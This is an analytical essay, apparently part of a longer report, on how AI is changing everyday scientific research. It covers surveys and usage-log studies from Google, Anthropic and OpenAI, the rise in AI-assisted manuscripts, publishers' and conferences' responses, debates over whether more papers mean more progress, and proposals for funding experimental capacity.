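The Riemann proof and AlphaFold attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what AI does for ordinary research. Surveys of scientists and records of their requests to AI give a wider view, although much of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the tools.

### What 637 scientists reported

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a study of how AI is changing scientific work. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combine three kinds of evidence:

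- about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM, which classifiers narrowed down to scientific work;
- an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, built for jobs such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather;
- a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

Scientists use LLMs mostly for code, general analysis and manuscripts. They use specialised models for predictions, simulations and data in their own fields, and the two sets of tasks overlap little. Unlocking by transfer has therefore reached a lot of desk work, but scientists still need specialised models.

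The evidence on bottlenecks comes from the survey. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports these results:

| What scientists said | Share |
|---|---|
| Their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown | 41% |
| They spend more than a tenth of the time AI saves on checking its output | 89% of those who save time |
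| They spend more than a quarter of it on checking | 46% of those who save time |

(For the third row, Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, gives 88%.)

On average, the scientists said AI saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who does 40 hours of work in 33 is working about 1.2 times as fast. If checking took a quarter of the saved time, or an hour and three quarters, and the seven hours don't already allow for it, the speed-up would fall to about 1.15. So for most people, checking reduces the gain but doesn't cancel it.

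Checking means different things in different fields. A mathematician might read through a proof, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, according to Gamble. Some of them may have counted the same laboratory work twice, once as time spent checking AI and again as the bottleneck that AI had exposed.

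"Downstream" also covers more than laboratory work. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, and the share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Both shares are well below 44%, which suggests that many people's bottlenecks moved to other late stages.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The survey asked about change over two years, and a laboratory that lost staff or funding in that time would report a growing backlog with or without AI. The Gemini records can't correct for these problems because they cover what people asked for, not what happened to their experiments.

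The three lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. Google sells the product that supposedly saves the seven hours, which is a reason to be cautious about that figure. The finding about bottlenecks is less favorable to AI, but it supports the case for automated laboratories, in which Google DeepMind is investing.

A bigger gap is that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, as Codreanu told Gamble. He suspects that many are worth considering, but if few are, the backlog creates little demand for automated testing.

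### What scientists ask AI to do

Two later studies used records from rival systems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. ITHome's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares how researchers spend their time with what they use Claude for:

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
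| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

A session may last a minute or a day, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But Claude clearly helps least with data collection, which includes most of the physical work, relative to the time it takes. If data collection still took 28.6% of researchers' time and everything else took none, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 3.5 times. The 28.6% is an average across fields as different as statistics, where a researcher may collect no data, and field ecology, where one may do little else for months.

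The Anthropic study also includes scenarios from an economic model. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, AI at its current level would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every non-physical stage, output there would rise by up to 15 or 16 times. The researchers present these figures as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

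*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more expertise.

According to OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of these scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. That is compatible with the small share of Claude sessions spent on ideas. Asking for a list of hypotheses takes minutes but testing one takes months, so even occasional use can produce as many hypotheses as a laboratory has time to test.

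The OpenAI team also questioned 251 of the scientists, who thought AI had nearly doubled the speed of their research tasks. But about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting its answers limited its value. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. All the participants had signed up for the plan, so few are likely to be AI sceptics.

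### More manuscripts and a weaker signal of quality

Scientists are producing more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* on more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* says that they linked LLM use to posting 36% to 60% more manuscripts. They inferred LLM use from the wording of the text. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because researchers who are about to have a productive year may be more likely to try a new tool.

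Their other result matters more for automation. Papers in more complex prose used to have a better chance of publication, but among papers written with an LLM, more complex prose went with a lower chance. Editors could once treat sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful work, because both took effort. Now anyone can produce such prose in seconds, so editors have to judge more papers on their content alone. Automating the writing stage therefore made the next stage, screening, harder for editors.

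Hao and co-workers found that the range of topics narrowed alongside the increase in papers. In the Google survey, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it had broadened research agendas in their field. Codreanu's explanation is that AI brings in ideas from other disciplines, but scientists choosing their next project are still drawn to problems that AI can help them finish.

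A neuroscientist writing in Persuasion blames the way institutions reward researchers. Researchers win only about 10% of the grants they apply for, and universities decide whether to keep them based on their publications and citations. In a Pew survey of American scientists, 69% said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. If this explanation is right, AI is making an old problem worse, and a better model wouldn't solve it.

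### How publishers have responded

Most journals allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen quoted by Xu, says that few authors disclose their use. Even if they all did, disclosure would not reduce the number of papers.

In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. LLMs had made it very easy to write these kinds of papers, which need no new results. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators but shifts it to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers.

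Some conferences are trying AI reviewing instead. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes pilots of what it calls experimental tools with ICML and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study were already using ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

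An AI reviewer can take on part of this stage by looking for wrong formulas, missing citations and claims that don't match a paper's data, and it doesn't get tired. Any real mistake it finds helps the editor, no matter who wrote the paper.

Using AI review to decide which papers to publish is riskier. Sakana's automated reviewer was as consistent as human reviewers, but copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, whereas the mistakes of different people partly cancel out. Authors can also run the same model on their drafts and revise until it approves, so an editor can learn very little from its approval. No reviewer, human or AI, can tell from a manuscript whether an experiment would work a second time, so AI review may shorten the backlog at journals but won't reduce the backlog of laboratory work.

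### Why more papers may not mean more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They call this the production–progress paradox. They argue that if something other than the production of papers limits science, using AI to produce more of them is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

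One mechanism Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a shortage of attention. In very large fields, researchers can't read everything, so they keep citing work that is already famous, and it is hard for new ideas to get noticed. Many more AI-assisted papers would make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence that scientists adopt AI faster than they learn to use it properly. Hundreds of papers in many fields contain leakage, an error in which information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes its predictions look better than they are.

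They also worry that AI could hold back understanding. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth kept their predictions fairly accurate by adding more circles to their model. An AI that predicts well could similarly help a field keep a wrong theory for longer.

The best reply is that the extra papers may have prevented a decline in progress. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, steady progress would take a growing amount of research. The figures can't show what would have happened with fewer papers.

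Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* adds a reason why expanding research with AI might work better than past expansions did. It cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average ability of American researchers fell by 37% to 53% as the profession grew, because the most able people tended to join first. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number grows. They can also read far more than a person can, which may ease the shortage of attention.

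Narayanan and Kapoor are right that paper counts are bad evidence of progress, and the counts can either overstate or understate it. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2, for example, submitted many more protein structures but published only slightly more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI could slow science as a whole is less certain, because it assumes that people will go on reading and rewarding papers as they do now. But Noahpinion's reply is based on the number of researchers, and even an unlimited number of them would have to share a limited supply of experiments.

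### Money for experiments

Google DeepMind wants governments to invest in testing. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time at experimental facilities, and the company suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and running time to people with computer predictions to test. The US government's Genesis Mission is meant to connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. Such policies would benefit Google DeepMind, as well as anyone who has a good hypothesis but no laboratory.

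The clearest public commitment is the US National Science Foundation's $100 million network of automated facilities. That is less than 4% of the cost of bringing one new drug to market, which an estimate cited by Tomašev and colleagues puts at $2.6 billion. The network could still do a lot for fields where experiments are cheap.

There is little evidence yet on whether such networks shorten backlogs. The project by OpenAI and Ginkgo comes closest to demonstrating this, but it tackled only one well-suited problem. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

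Some research capacity is hard to expand even with more money. Clinical trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make suitable volunteers scarcer. If AI produces treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from and may take longer.

Google DeepMind pays scientists to test its agents' hypotheses. This gets experiments done, but the company has an interest in which tests of its own product people hear about. A public funder could learn more by testing a random sample of hypotheses from several laboratories' backlogs, without telling the testers which came from AI and which from people. A few hundred cheap tests would give a rough success rate for both kinds, which would show whether the backlog that 41% of scientists report is worth clearing.

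Until then, someone has to decide which hypotheses to test first. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Tomašev and colleagues propose an economy in which AI agents and human researchers bid for scarce resources and are paid for their contributions. Prices would discourage agents from requesting a costly experiment when a cheap one would do. But setting prices requires estimating what results are worth, and they acknowledge that this value is not always predictable or reducible to money. Basic research would probably do badly in such a market without public subsidy.

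The proposal with the best record is to fund new open datasets like the Protein Data Bank, though that archive also shows how expensive such datasets can be. Google DeepMind suggests AI agents could help choose which datasets to fund. Human experts have tried something similar for fusion energy, but collecting the data is much harder than choosing a dataset.

Existing records can help in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues note that hospital records, for example, show which treatments and outcomes go together but not which caused which, so researchers can more easily use them to rule out weak ideas than to confirm good ones. Tomašev and colleagues also want researchers to be able to sell negative results, which journals rarely publish. Laboratories could shorten their queues if they could search one another's negative results, much as the yeast group at Chalmers used its own stored data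 to reject a hypothesis.
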